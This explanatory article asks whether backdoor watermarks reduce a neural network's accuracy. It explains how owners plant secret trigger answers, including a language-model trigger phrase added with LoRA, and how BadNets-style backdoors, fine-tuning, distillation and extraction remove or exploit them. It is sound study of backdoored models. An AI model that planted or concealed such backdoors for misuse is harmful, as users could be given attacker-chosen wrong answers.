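# Does a backdoor watermark reduce a model's accuracy? The evidence, and the schemes proved to be lossless

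## How a backdoor watermark is embedded and checked

A backdoor watermark marks a machine-learning model as its owner's property. The owner picks a set of secret inputs, the triggers, and trains the model to give a secret answer to each. On all other inputs, the model should still do its ordinary job, called the primary task, such as sorting photographs or answering questions. To check a suspicious model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts the secret answers it returns.

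A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Teaching it the watermark's secret answers means adjusting those numbers again, so some loss of accuracy on the primary task would not be surprising. Researchers have measured that loss many times, and for a few designs they have proved, under stated assumptions, that nobody without the key can detect any loss.

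### Why an owner would want a mark

Good models are expensive to produce because training takes expertise, hardware, and data that must be collected, cleaned and labelled (Boenisch, 2020, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*). They are worth stealing and hard to protect, since every answer reveals something about the model. A watermark lets the owner recognise a stolen copy and claim ownership, but it does not prevent the theft.

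In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues introduced the backdoor watermark in the form that most later work starts from. They had a fairly mild case in mind, in which a company sells a trained network and the customer passes it on in breach of the licence. The stakes have since risen. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

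A model watermark helps to trace a network, whereas the better-known text watermark helps to trace a passage. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) explains an example of a text watermark, the signal in much of Claude's writing.

How an owner can check a suspect model for a watermark depends on their access to it. An owner with white-box access can inspect the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Some watermarks are stored in the weights, so checking for them requires white-box access. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes an early method that steers one layer's weights during training until multiplying them by a secret matrix yields the owner's string of bits. But someone who runs a stolen model behind a paid web service is unlikely to hand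 over the weights. A large part of the appeal of backdoor watermarks is that they need only black-box access.

### From attack to ownership mark

Researchers first studied backdoors in neural networks as a threat. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. They built a US street sign classifier that identified stop signs as speed limit signs when a particular sticker was on them. Such a network performs as well as the best honestly trained ones on the customer's test images, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. The street sign backdoor could persist even after the network was retrained for another task.

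An owner who wants a hidden mark needs much the same properties as an attacker who plants a backdoor. The mark should stay invisible in normal use, respond to inputs that only its maker knows, and survive later training. Adi and colleagues therefore used the same technique, but with the owner holding the secret instead of an attacker. Both uses are possible because large networks have more parameters than their task requires, so many different settings of the weights work about equally well. Training can look for one of these settings that also gives the chosen answers to the secret inputs.

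### One classifier and 100 abstract pictures

Papers on backdoor watermarks often use two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both are collections of small photographs, with ten classes (such as "automobile") in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. A model's accuracy on either is the share of held-out test pictures it assigns to the right class.

To watermark a ten-class image classifier, Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images that show none of the ten classes and gave each a random label, so a swirl of colour might be labelled "automobile". These labelled images are the trigger set. During training, they added two trigger images to each batch of 100 photographs. They also tried four and eight per batch, but two worked best. The trained network reproduced all 100 random labels, while an unmarked network matched only 7.

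The owner finds a suspect service and sends it the 100 pictures. If 60 of the answers match, the owner has to work out how likely that result would be for a model trained independently of the owner's.

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, set out the test in a clean form. With K triggers and C classes, an unrelated model matches any given random label with probability 1/C, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of M or more matches is

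p = Σ (K choose j) · (1/C)^j · (1 − 1/C)^(K − j), summed over j from M to K.

With 100 triggers and ten classes, an innocent model should match about 10 labels, with a standard deviation of 3. The probability of at least 21 matches is below one in a thousand, and the probability of at least 60 is roughly 2.2 × 10⁻³⁴. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose which 60 labels match, and each has a probability of 0.1⁶⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶². Multiplying these and adding the smaller terms for 61 or more matches gives the total.

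The chance of a false alarm does not depend on how evenly a classifier guesses, because the owner's labels are random. A real classifier may well put most abstract pictures in the same class, but if it calls every trigger a frog, about ten of the 100 labels will be "frog" anyway. Poursiami and colleagues tested the formula with 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the mark under test. Their main set-up has 50 triggers, and with ten classes, 14 matches are enough to reach the one-in-a-thousand level. At that threshold, the formula predicts false alarms in 0.029% of trials; they observed 0.014% on one ten-class dataset and 0.042% on the other.

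The calculation is valid only if the owner fixed the labels before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise anybody could send 100 unusual pictures to any model, record its answers, and present the list as a trigger set with a perfect score. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. The owner publishes a short string computed from the triggers and labels. Nobody can work out the triggers or labels from the string, and the owner cannot swap in different ones later. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the string on a time-stamped public board before any dispute arises.

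### Two ways of putting the mark in

The procedure just described trains the model from scratch, with the triggers included from the first batch. An owner who already has a good model and does not want to repeat the full training can instead fine-tune it, which means continuing its training for a while with the triggers added.

In both cases training minimises one total error over one set of weights. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, express this as finding the weights θ that minimise the loss over the union of the training data and the trigger set. Each training step computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the current batch of photographs and triggers, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. No part of the network is set aside for the triggers, so a weight that helps to tell cats from dogs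 can also change because the network is learning to label a swirl as "automobile".

When a watermark is embedded while a model is trained from scratch, there is no earlier, unmarked version to compare with. Li and colleagues point out that the weights that host the watermark may not exist until the training run that embeds it. To measure the watermark's effect on accuracy, the owner must train a separate unmarked model, and two training runs differ a little in accuracy by chance alone.

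The choice also affects how well the mark survives further training. Adi and colleagues tested both kinds of marked model, and marks embedded from scratch survived as well as or better than those added by fine-tuning in every variant of that training. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where replacing the output layer and retraining the whole network severely damaged a mark added by fine-tuning. With either method, test accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the unmarked model's on both CIFAR benchmarks.

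Language models can be watermarked by the same method, with text in place of pictures. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) gives the example of a rare phrase such as "Trigger_XYZ" that makes the model reply "Model by TeamX". The model is trained on 200 ordinary and 200 triggered examples using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This does not guarantee that performance on the primary task is preserved, because the added matrices also take part in computing the ordinary answers. To leave the ordinary computation unchanged, a design has to put the mark on a separate branch beside the model.

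### What the mark has to satisfy

Adi and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. KeyGen produces a secret marking key containing the triggers and their labels, and a public verification key containing commitments to them. Mark takes a model M and the marking key and returns a watermarked model M̂. Verify takes both keys and a suspect model, checks that the commitments open correctly, queries the model on the triggers, and accepts if all but a small fraction ε of the answers match the labels.

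Their condition on accuracy is that the scheme be functionality-preserving. Write f(x) for the true label of an input x, and let x range over the inputs that have a true label at all, which excludes abstract swirls. Then

Pr[M(x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[M̂(x) = f(x)].

The condition means that the watermarked model is right about as often as the host model. It compares two averages and does not specify how close they must be for ≈ to hold.

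Adi and colleagues prove that their construction meets this condition, but the proof assumes a backdooring algorithm that, by definition, returns a model with an error of at most ε on ordinary inputs outside the trigger set. With n triggers among |D| possible inputs, the total error is then at most ε + n/|D|. The second term is negligible because the number of possible images is enormous, so wrong answers on the triggers themselves add almost nothing to the total error. Because the proof assumes low error on other inputs, it doesn't establish whether training on the triggers makes a real network less accurate on them. That has to be measured.

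Unremovability, or resistance to removal, is defined by a game. The adversary receives the marked model and the public key, and wins by producing a model that is about as accurate but does not pass Verify. The definition has to limit the adversary's computing time, because anyone with enough data and hardware could train a clean model from scratch.

Two more conditions concern forged claims. Nobody should be able to prepare a key in advance that claims models they have never seen, and nobody who knows only the public key should be able to pass as the owner. The random labels and the commitments ensure both. A thief can still add a second watermark to a stolen model, which gives two people valid claims to it, but the earlier timestamp settles the dispute. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) covers a worse case, in which someone dishonestly claims a model that another person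 trained independently, even one with a timestamp.

Proving ownership reveals the secret triggers. A thief can then retrain the model on them with different labels, so the same triggers can't be relied on again. Adi and colleagues consider embedding several trigger sets and revealing a new one at each dispute, but they note that too many sets would reduce the model's accuracy. They also sketch a version that uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier without revealing the triggers.

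### How a mark gets lost

When the new holder fine-tunes the model on new data, the weights change, which can erase the secret answers. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero to reduce the computation needed to run a model. Distillation trains a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of an existing one. Model extraction does this against the owner's will by sending queries to a black-box service and training a substitute on the replies.

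Adi and colleagues found their watermark hard to remove by fine-tuning, but Ngo and colleagues cite later studies in which fine-tuning removed most backdoor watermarks. Ngo and colleagues also found that a faded watermark can come back. Retraining the altered model on the original, trigger-free data restored up to 100% of the trigger answers for some kinds of trigger, provided the weights had not changed too much.

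A watermark can still be good evidence after part of it is lost. After Adi and colleagues retrained their models on STL-10, another image collection, the CIFAR-10 model still gave 72 of the 100 trigger answers and the CIFAR-100 model gave 62. Both figures are far above chance, but the researchers had to restore the original output layer to get them, which an owner with only black-box access to the suspect model could not do.

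Extraction is harder to defend against. Poursiami and colleagues worked mainly with hyperdimensional classifiers, a lightweight design that stores one long vector per class, and used conventional neural networks for comparison. Extraction removed the watermark from all of them. A thief copies the model by querying it with ordinary inputs, and the answers reveal little about how it responds to abstract patterns. The 2026 accusations against Chinese developers concern this kind of copying. One response is to tie the triggers closely to the primary task, so that a thief cannot discard the watermark without losing much of the performance as well. Ngo and colleagues trace this approach to work on "entangled" watermarks.

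## What it means for accuracy to be preserved

A watermark is worth having only if the model still does its ordinary job well. Papers on backdoor watermarks usually report that it does, but this can mean several things. The weakest claim is that the watermarked model scores about as well on a test set as the host model (the model before watermarking). A stronger claim is that the two models give the same answer to each ordinary input, though they may still differ on triggers and on inputs an attacker has altered. The strongest claim is that nobody without the key can tell the two models apart.

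### Equal scores on a test set

A test score is an estimate of how often the model would be right on all the inputs it might receive. If the model is right with probability p and the test has n images, the standard error of that estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so at 94% accuracy the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points. The true accuracy could easily be almost half a point higher or lower than the measured one.

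When two models are tested on the same n images, only the images that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in score. If these make up a share d of the test, and the models are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) found that separately trained networks with 94% accuracy disagree on 5.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so d is at most 5.7% and the standard error at most about 0.24 points. For a fine-tuned copy that disagrees with the host model on only 1% of the images, the standard error would be at most about 0.1 points. A test can therefore detect a smaller loss of accuracy when the watermark changes fewer of the model's predictions.

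Training also adds variation, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained the same kind of network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. An earlier experiment with 500 seeds, in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), produced accuracies near 90.5% as often as near 91.0%.

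Suppose an owner trains one model with a watermark and one without. By Jordan's figures, the difference in their accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.21 points (0.15 × √2) even if the watermark had no effect. The largest gap that Adi and colleagues reported on the CIFAR benchmarks, 0.4 points, is about twice that, so a single pair of runs is not enough to tell whether the watermark caused it. Detecting a drop of 0.1 points at two standard errors would take about 18 runs of each kind.

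Most of this variation comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. He estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about 20 times smaller than the variance in test scores, which implies that true accuracy has a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 points. A real loss of 0.1 points would therefore be larger than the usual differences between seeds, but detecting it would take far more test images or training runs than most watermark papers use.

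### The same answer to each input

Two models that are each 94% accurate can disagree on as many as 12% of inputs. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and each is wrong on 6% of inputs, so disagreement reaches 12% when they never make a mistake on the same input. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that, in general, the rate of disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates.

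Real networks disagree about half as often as this limit allows. The networks that disagreed on 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images had error rates of about 6%. On CIFAR-100, they were wrong on 26.7% of images and disagreed on 26.8%. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) also reports, on several datasets, that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as either one is wrong.

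Two models can have similar accuracy and still give different answers on many inputs. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on random resamples of the same chemistry data. Across nine benchmarks, pairs of retrained models differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but gave different answers for 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

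If two models disagree on a share c of the test inputs, their accuracies on that test differ by at most c. Models that agree on 99.5% of the inputs therefore have accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. But two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs.

The distinction matters to anyone whose systems rely on the host model's predictions. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that changed predictions can disrupt downstream systems without improving accuracy. A bank that has set its review thresholds around one model's answers would have reason to care if a watermarked replacement flagged different customers, even if it were equally accurate overall.

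*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines "utility preservation" by agreement, requiring the share of test inputs on which the watermarked model and the host disagree to stay below a small constant. Its evidence, however, is accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was about 79% before embedding and 79.47% after. Two models with those scores could still disagree on roughly 40% of the images.

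Measuring agreement also requires an unmarked model to compare with, and there is none when the watermark is embedded during training from scratch. A separately trained unmarked model would disagree with the marked one on several per cent of inputs even if the watermark had no effect. Fixing the seed doesn't fully solve this. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order, and the finished networks still disagreed on 3.7% of CIFAR-10 images because graphics processors do not repeat their arithmetic exactly.

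### Deep fidelity: keeping the features and the boundaries

Fidelity is how closely the watermarked model keeps the host model's behaviour on the primary task. Hua and Teoh (2022), in *Deep Fidelity in DNN Watermarking*, reviewed 13 backdoor schemes and found that the fidelity of each was measured only by accuracy.

The paper's opening example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's second-to-last layer has just two neurons, so each image becomes a point on a plane and each digit a cluster of points. The host model scored 99.47%. A version trained from scratch with the triggers scored 99.41%, a loss of six images in 10,000, and gave the secret answer to every trigger. But the clusters had moved. The 3s lay beside the 5s in the host model, so a badly written 3 would most likely be mistaken for a 5, whereas they lay beside the 7s in the watermarked model.

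This is weaker evidence against watermarking than it looks. The two error rates add up to 1.12%, so the models can disagree on at most about one test digit in 90. Hua and Teoh also attribute the rearrangement to random starting weights and shuffled data, which would rearrange the clusters of a second unmarked model too. They are concerned about the unfamiliar images a model receives after release, including some that belong to none of its classes. The layout of the clusters could affect many more answers on those images.

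One remedy would be to keep the weights close to the host's. Watermarks for pictures and video follow the same principle, since the marked picture should differ little from the original. For a network, the equivalent measure is the total weight loss, the squared distance between the host's weights Ŵ and the watermarked model's weights W̃:

L_TWL = ‖W̃ − Ŵ‖²

How far a model's weights move is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. In one MNIST test, fine-tuning with a penalty on weight changes kept this distance down to 6.0, but the features (the numbers that the second-to-last layer produces for each image) moved by an average squared distance of 688. Hua and Teoh's method moved the weights by 338, or 56 times as far, but the features by only 0.4.

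That method treats a classifier as two parts. The first part turns image i into its features, zᵢ. The last layer then compares the features with one weight vector per class, and the softmax function, σ, turns the results into probabilities. The model answers with the most probable class. "Deep fidelity" means preserving both the features and the last layer, so the model's answers cannot change.

The last layer is the easy part, because the owner can freeze it at the host's values, Ŵ_P. Earlier research had found that networks with a fixed last layer learn just as well. To hold the features in place, Hua and Teoh offer a choice of two penalties, summed over the training images:

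L_PFL = Σᵢ ‖z̃ᵢ − ẑᵢ‖²

L_SPL = Σᵢ D_KL[σ(Ŵ_Pᵀẑᵢ) ‖ σ(Ŵ_Pᵀz̃ᵢ)]

The penultimate feature loss, L_PFL, penalises any change in the features. The softmax probability-distribution loss, L_SPL, penalises changes in the resulting probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then minimises the error on the triggers plus a multiple of one of these penalties. It does not use the labels of the ordinary images, which serve only to keep the features from changing.

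Two results in Bhojanapalli and colleagues help connect the second penalty with agreement. A model's lead is the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. They prove that two models can label an input differently only if the absolute differences between their class probabilities add up to more than the smaller of the two leads. They also use a standard inequality that caps this total at √(2 D_KL). If the KL divergence on an image is 0.001, the total is at most 0.045, so the models can label the image differently only if at least one has a lead under 4.5 percentage points.

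The CIFAR experiments used random-noise images as triggers, and every method in the table learned all of them. The feature change is the average of ‖z̃ᵢ − ẑᵢ‖² over the training images.

| Embedding method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 feature change | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 feature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (host model) | 86.44% | – | 75.50% | – |
| Fine-tune all layers | 86.36% | 6.29 | 74.64% | 59.07 |
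| Fine-tune all layers, penalise weight change | 86.04% | 2.83 | 72.23% | 33.26 |
| Fix last layer | 86.48% | 17.29 | 75.36% | 98.02 |
| Fix last layer, penalise feature change | 86.45% | 0.87 | 75.73% | 1.51 |
| Fix last layer, penalise probability change | 86.47% | 0.12 | 75.77% | 16.32 |

On CIFAR-10, every method except the one with the weight penalty scored within 0.08 points of the host model, which is far too close to rank them. The method with the highest accuracy, which only freezes the last layer, also moved the features most. On CIFAR-100, the weight penalty lowered accuracy by more than three points, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 0.86. Models trained with either of Hua and Teoh's penalties scored slightly above the host, but by less than a test of this size can establish. Because they measured the features on training images, their results show that the model still represents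 familiar data in the same way, but not how often the watermarked model changes its answer on new data.

Deep fidelity needs a host model to copy, so the owner has to add the mark by fine-tuning, which tends to make the mark less durable. After Hua and Teoh fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 model for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data), it still gave 100% of its trigger answers if the mark had been embedded from scratch, but 1.2% if the mark had been added by fine-tuning with a fixed last layer. The method also assumes a classifier with a linear last layer, and Hua and Teoh do not consider it straightforward to extend to language models.

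### Resistance to adversarial inputs

High average agreement can hide a loss of accuracy on one kind of input. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately crude watermark by training a CIFAR-100 model to label images of one class as another. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled every image of that class, yet its overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because one class makes up a hundredth of the test set.

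Their main concern is adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. They argue that teaching a network false labels creates a shortcut from some feature of the triggers to the planted answer, and that an attacker can exploit this shortcut without knowing the triggers. The attacker searches for one small alteration δ that makes the model wrong as often as possible when added to many different images. This alteration can set off the same response as the owner's secret pattern without matching it.

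Zhu and colleagues tested four watermarks on Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. Two were the entangled watermark and a watermark that uses random smoothing of the weights to resist removal. The other two were the margin-based watermark, which pushes its triggers away from the boundaries between classes, and MEA-Defender, which builds its triggers by mixing images from two classes. The first attack makes the same change to every picture, altering at most 200 pixels, or under 0.5% of the image. The second tailors a change of up to 50 pixels to each picture.

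| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success of the shared alteration | Success of the tailored alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Random smoothing | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Margin-based | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' own | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

Random smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy by about one point, which many papers would call negligible, while the success rate of the shared alteration rose from 2.4% to 71%. That rate had a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, which is far smaller than the increase.

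The margin-based watermark looks much safer. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to adversarial training on the triggers, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs. When they adversarially trained an unmarked model too, it was consistently more robust than the watermarked one.

The search for a shared alteration uses the network's gradients, so it suits an attacker who has the weights or a close copy. Many of the people a watermark is meant to catch have one or the other, as does anyone attacking an openly released model. The four schemes do not include Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures. Zhu and colleagues cite theory that memorising any wrong labels weakens resistance, but how large the effect is for pictures that have no right label is a separate question.

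Their own watermark avoids false labels. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, produces pictures that clearly belong to a class but that the classifier gets wrong. The owner then trains the classifier to label a secret selection of them correctly. To verify the watermark, the owner compares accuracy on that selection with accuracy on similar pictures left out of training. The watermarked model was harder to attack with tailored alterations than the unmarked one. Its accuracy was 0.3 points lower, a difference smaller than the spread between runs.

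A later scheme, *ComMark* (2025), includes a related check. Its triggers are images compressed in a particular way, and they worked over 99% of the time, while other kinds of image artefact set off the watermark at most 18.99% of the time. This is reassuring about accidental triggering, but it doesn't show that the scheme resists an attacker who searches for an alteration that works.

### Wrong answers as a harm in themselves

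In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) object to backdoor watermarks even when they preserve accuracy on ordinary data, because an adversary who discovers the backdoor can use it to cause wrong predictions on demand. They call a watermark harmless only if the model performs about as well as the original on both the ordinary data and the trigger set, and the owner has planted no pattern that can set off malicious predictions.

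Their alternative leaves the trigger's label correct and hides the owner's message in the reasons for the answer. The owner cuts a trigger into k parts, one for each bit of the message. To read the message, the owner sends the model many copies of the trigger with random parts blanked out, and records how much probability it gives the correct class each time. A regression then estimates how much each part contributes:

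w = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀv

Each row of M lists which parts were visible in one copy, v holds the recorded probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that stabilizes the estimate. A part stands for a 1 if its weight in w is positive or zero, and for a 0 otherwise. During embedding, an extra term in the training loss pushes each weight towards the sign the owner has chosen, while the usual term keeps the predicted labels correct.

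Shao and colleagues compare this with backdoors using a "harmless degree" H, which scores the model on the test images and triggers together and counts a planted answer as an error. With 1,024 triggers made by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, a backdoor watermark scored 90.17% on the ordinary test but 79.93% on H. The explanation watermark scored 90.38% and 90.39%. The backdoor's drop of 10.24 points is exactly 1,024 triggers divided by 10,000 test images, so H reveals no damage to the model beyond the planted answers. H counts those answers as errors even when the triggers are pure noise and have no correct class.

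The explanation watermark sometimes lowers ordinary accuracy more than a backdoor watermark does. With 1,024 bits and a visible patch on the trigger, it scored 89.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.03% for the backdoor and 90.54% for the unmarked model. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a 1,024-bit mark in a black-edged trigger lowered accuracy from 76.38% to 72.84%, though shorter messages usually lowered it by well under a percentage point.

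Watermarking also worsened the performance of language models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. For GPT-2, an early language model, a 128-bit watermark raised perplexity from 39.49 to 48.99 on one dataset. Shao and colleagues consider such changes small because perplexity is an exponential measure, and on the underlying logarithmic scale the rise is about 6%. It is still a loss on the primary task, although the watermark's designers call it harmless.

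How much the objection matters depends on who can find the triggers. If only the owner can, users never see the wrong answers, and an abstract swirl used as a trigger has no right answer anyway. Zhu and colleagues' attacks make it hard to assume the triggers will stay secret when training has spread the planted behaviour to inputs that merely resemble them.

### Indistinguishable to any efficient observer

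The strongest claim is that an observer with realistic computing power but no key can do at most negligibly better than guessing when trying to tell the watermarked service from the original by querying it. A noticeable drop in accuracy would let such an observer tell them apart, so a proof of this claim rules out such a drop without a test set.

| If this holds | Equal accuracy? | Same answers to ordinary inputs? | Same resistance to adversarial inputs? | No planted wrong answers? |
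|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | – | No: two models at 94% can disagree on up to 12% | No: one point of accuracy can go with a large rise in attack success | No |
| Same answers to 99.5% of ordinary inputs | Yes, to within 0.5 points | – | No: attackers alter the inputs | No: triggers need not be ordinary inputs |
| Same resistance to adversarial inputs | No | No | – | Only for triggers that are small alterations of ordinary inputs |
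| No planted wrong answers | No: the explanation watermark cost up to 3.5 points | No | Not guaranteed | – |
| Indistinguishable by querying | Yes, up to a negligible difference | Yes, if the observer can also consult the original | Yes, for attacks that rely on queries alone | No: they remain, but nobody without the key can feasibly find them |

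## Embedding as multi-task learning

Embedding a watermark by training comes with no guarantee that strong, because the same weights must handle both the model's original task and the watermark. This is a form of multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together and shares some or all of its weights between them. Sharing helps if something the network learns for one task is useful for the other, but it hurts if the two tasks require different values for the same weights.

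### The joint loss

Most schemes that embed by training minimise a sum of two losses. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, write it in this form:

L(θ) = L₀(θ) + λ · L_WM(θ, K, m)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The primary loss, L₀, measures the error on ordinary training data. It is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. The watermark loss, L_WM, measures how far the model's answers to the owner's triggers, K, are from the answers that encode the owner's message, m. One answer from a ten-class classifier can carry three bits, so a message of 1,500 bits takes 500 triggers. The owner chooses the multiplier λ, which sets how much the watermark loss counts.

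A plain backdoor fits the same formula. Adi and colleagues add two triggers to every 100 photographs, so averaging the loss over a batch amounts to setting λ at 0.02. Even with this small λ, the network trains on each trigger ten times as often as on each photograph. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them takes 500 batches, which include 1,000 triggers drawn from a set of only 100.

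Each training step moves the weights a short distance η against the gradient of the total. If g₀ and g_WM are the gradients of the two losses, the step changes the primary loss by roughly

−η(‖g₀‖² + λ g₀ · g_WM).

When the gradients point in similar directions, the product g₀ · g_WM is positive and the watermark speeds up learning on the primary task. If they point in opposing directions and the product is negative enough, the primary loss rises. In a fully trained host model, g₀ is close to zero, so the first steps of fine-tuning depend almost entirely on the watermark's gradient. The gradient of the primary loss counteracts it only after the weights have moved.

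### A model with one weight, then two

The smallest example has a single weight, w. Let the primary loss be (w − 1)², so that the host model sits at w = 1, and let the watermark loss be (w + 1)², which is zero at w = −1. Setting the derivative of the joint loss to zero gives

w = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), with a primary loss of 4λ²/(1 + λ)².

At λ = 0.1 the weight settles at about 0.82 and the primary loss rises slightly, from 0 to 0.033, but the model has hardly learned the watermark, whose loss has fallen only from 4 to 3.31. Raising λ to 10 swaps the two losses, to 3.31 for the primary task and 0.033 for the watermark. At every setting in between, the square roots of the two losses add up to 2, so the owner can lower one loss only by raising the other.

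Suppose we add a second weight, v, that only the watermark uses, and the watermark loss becomes (w + v + 1)². Both losses are then zero at w = 1 and v = −2, whatever the value of λ. The tasks still share w, but the second weight lets the model fit both.

Training reaches that solution indirectly. It starts from the host model, with w = 1 and v = 0, where the watermark's gradient is equally large for both weights, so w moves away from 1 before the primary loss brings it back. At λ = 0.1, with very small steps, the primary loss rises to about 0.021 and then returns to zero. An owner who stops fine-tuning early can therefore end up with a higher primary loss that more training would have removed.

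In a real network, v corresponds to a feature that triggers have and ordinary inputs lack. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, and the model multiplies the first by w and the second by v and adds the results. Ordinary training inputs are (1, 0) and the trigger is (1, 1), which reproduces the example exactly. Now suppose a new photograph has a trace of the trigger's feature, say (1, 0.1). The model outputs 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 instead of 1, a loss of 0.04. That is more than the one-weight model lost at λ = 0.1, even though both training losses are zero. Spare capacity removes the loss that the watermark causes on the training data, but the loss on new data depends on how much ordinary inputs resemble the triggers.

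### The case against embedding by training

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) also start from the multi-task view in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, and argue for abandoning embedding by training. This argument motivates BranchWM, their design that puts the watermark on a separate branch.

They say that fine-tuning or retraining a model to hold a backdoor "essentially constitutes multitask learning". This is right for any scheme that minimises the joint loss. Training minimises the same sum of losses even if a plain backdoor is described as a single task, classification, on a slightly larger dataset.

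They add that training entangles the two tasks, which is also true of ordinary embedding. Sharing weights makes interference possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two-weight model, for example, shares w between its tasks and ends up with no loss on either.

Designers have tried special loss functions, careful selection of which weights to change, and many kinds of trigger, but Zhao and colleagues find no reliable theoretical guarantee that any of these leaves the primary task undistorted. That seems fair, since Adi and colleagues assume a low error in their proof, and Hua and Teoh's penalties act only on the images used in fine-tuning.

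Still, the lack of a proof that a watermark preserves accuracy is not evidence that it reduces accuracy. Nobody can prove in advance how accurate an ordinary classifier will be on new photographs either, so its owner tests it. The same kind of test can put an upper bound of a few tenths of a percentage point on the accuracy lost to a watermark.

The lack of theory means that a loss cannot be ruled out. Zhao and colleagues go further, saying that training-based methods "probably degrade primary task performance". Their evidence is the accuracy results that designers of earlier schemes reported for image classifiers, so the strength of the claim depends on how large those losses were and which designs produced them. The argument matters little to an owner who can accept a loss too small to measure, but more to one who has promised customers that the model's behaviour will not change at all.

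### How much room a large network has

The usual reply is that large networks have spare capacity. *RIGA* (2019) stores its watermark in the weights, which works because many of them matter little to the primary task. Adi and colleagues' backdoor depends on the same spare capacity.

*Merkle-Sign* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) measured how many watermarks one network can hold. It considered federated learning, in which many parties train one model together and each may want its own mark in it. Li, Wang and Liew embedded one watermark after another in the same network until its error rate doubled. A network that began at 91.5% accuracy, for example, could take marks until it fell to 83%. Two of the schemes they tested were backdoors. One used random patterns as triggers, and the other, Wonder Filter, used a stamp with pixel values of ±2000, far outside the range of any photograph.

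| Network and dataset | Accuracy before marking | Random patterns: marks before error doubled | Wonder Filter: marks before error doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 97.71% | 13 | 17 |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 61.45% | 7 | 33 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 89.10% | 572 | 663 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 91.50% | 612 | 773 |

Seven marks were enough to double the small network's errors on CIFAR-10, so it behaves much like the one-weight model. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, needed 612 marks for its errors to double. If the damage built up evenly, each mark lowered its accuracy by about 0.014 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect. In every case, there was room for more marks with Wonder Filter than with random patterns, which Li and colleagues attribute to how little its triggers look like ordinary images. The second feature in the toy example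 works the same way.

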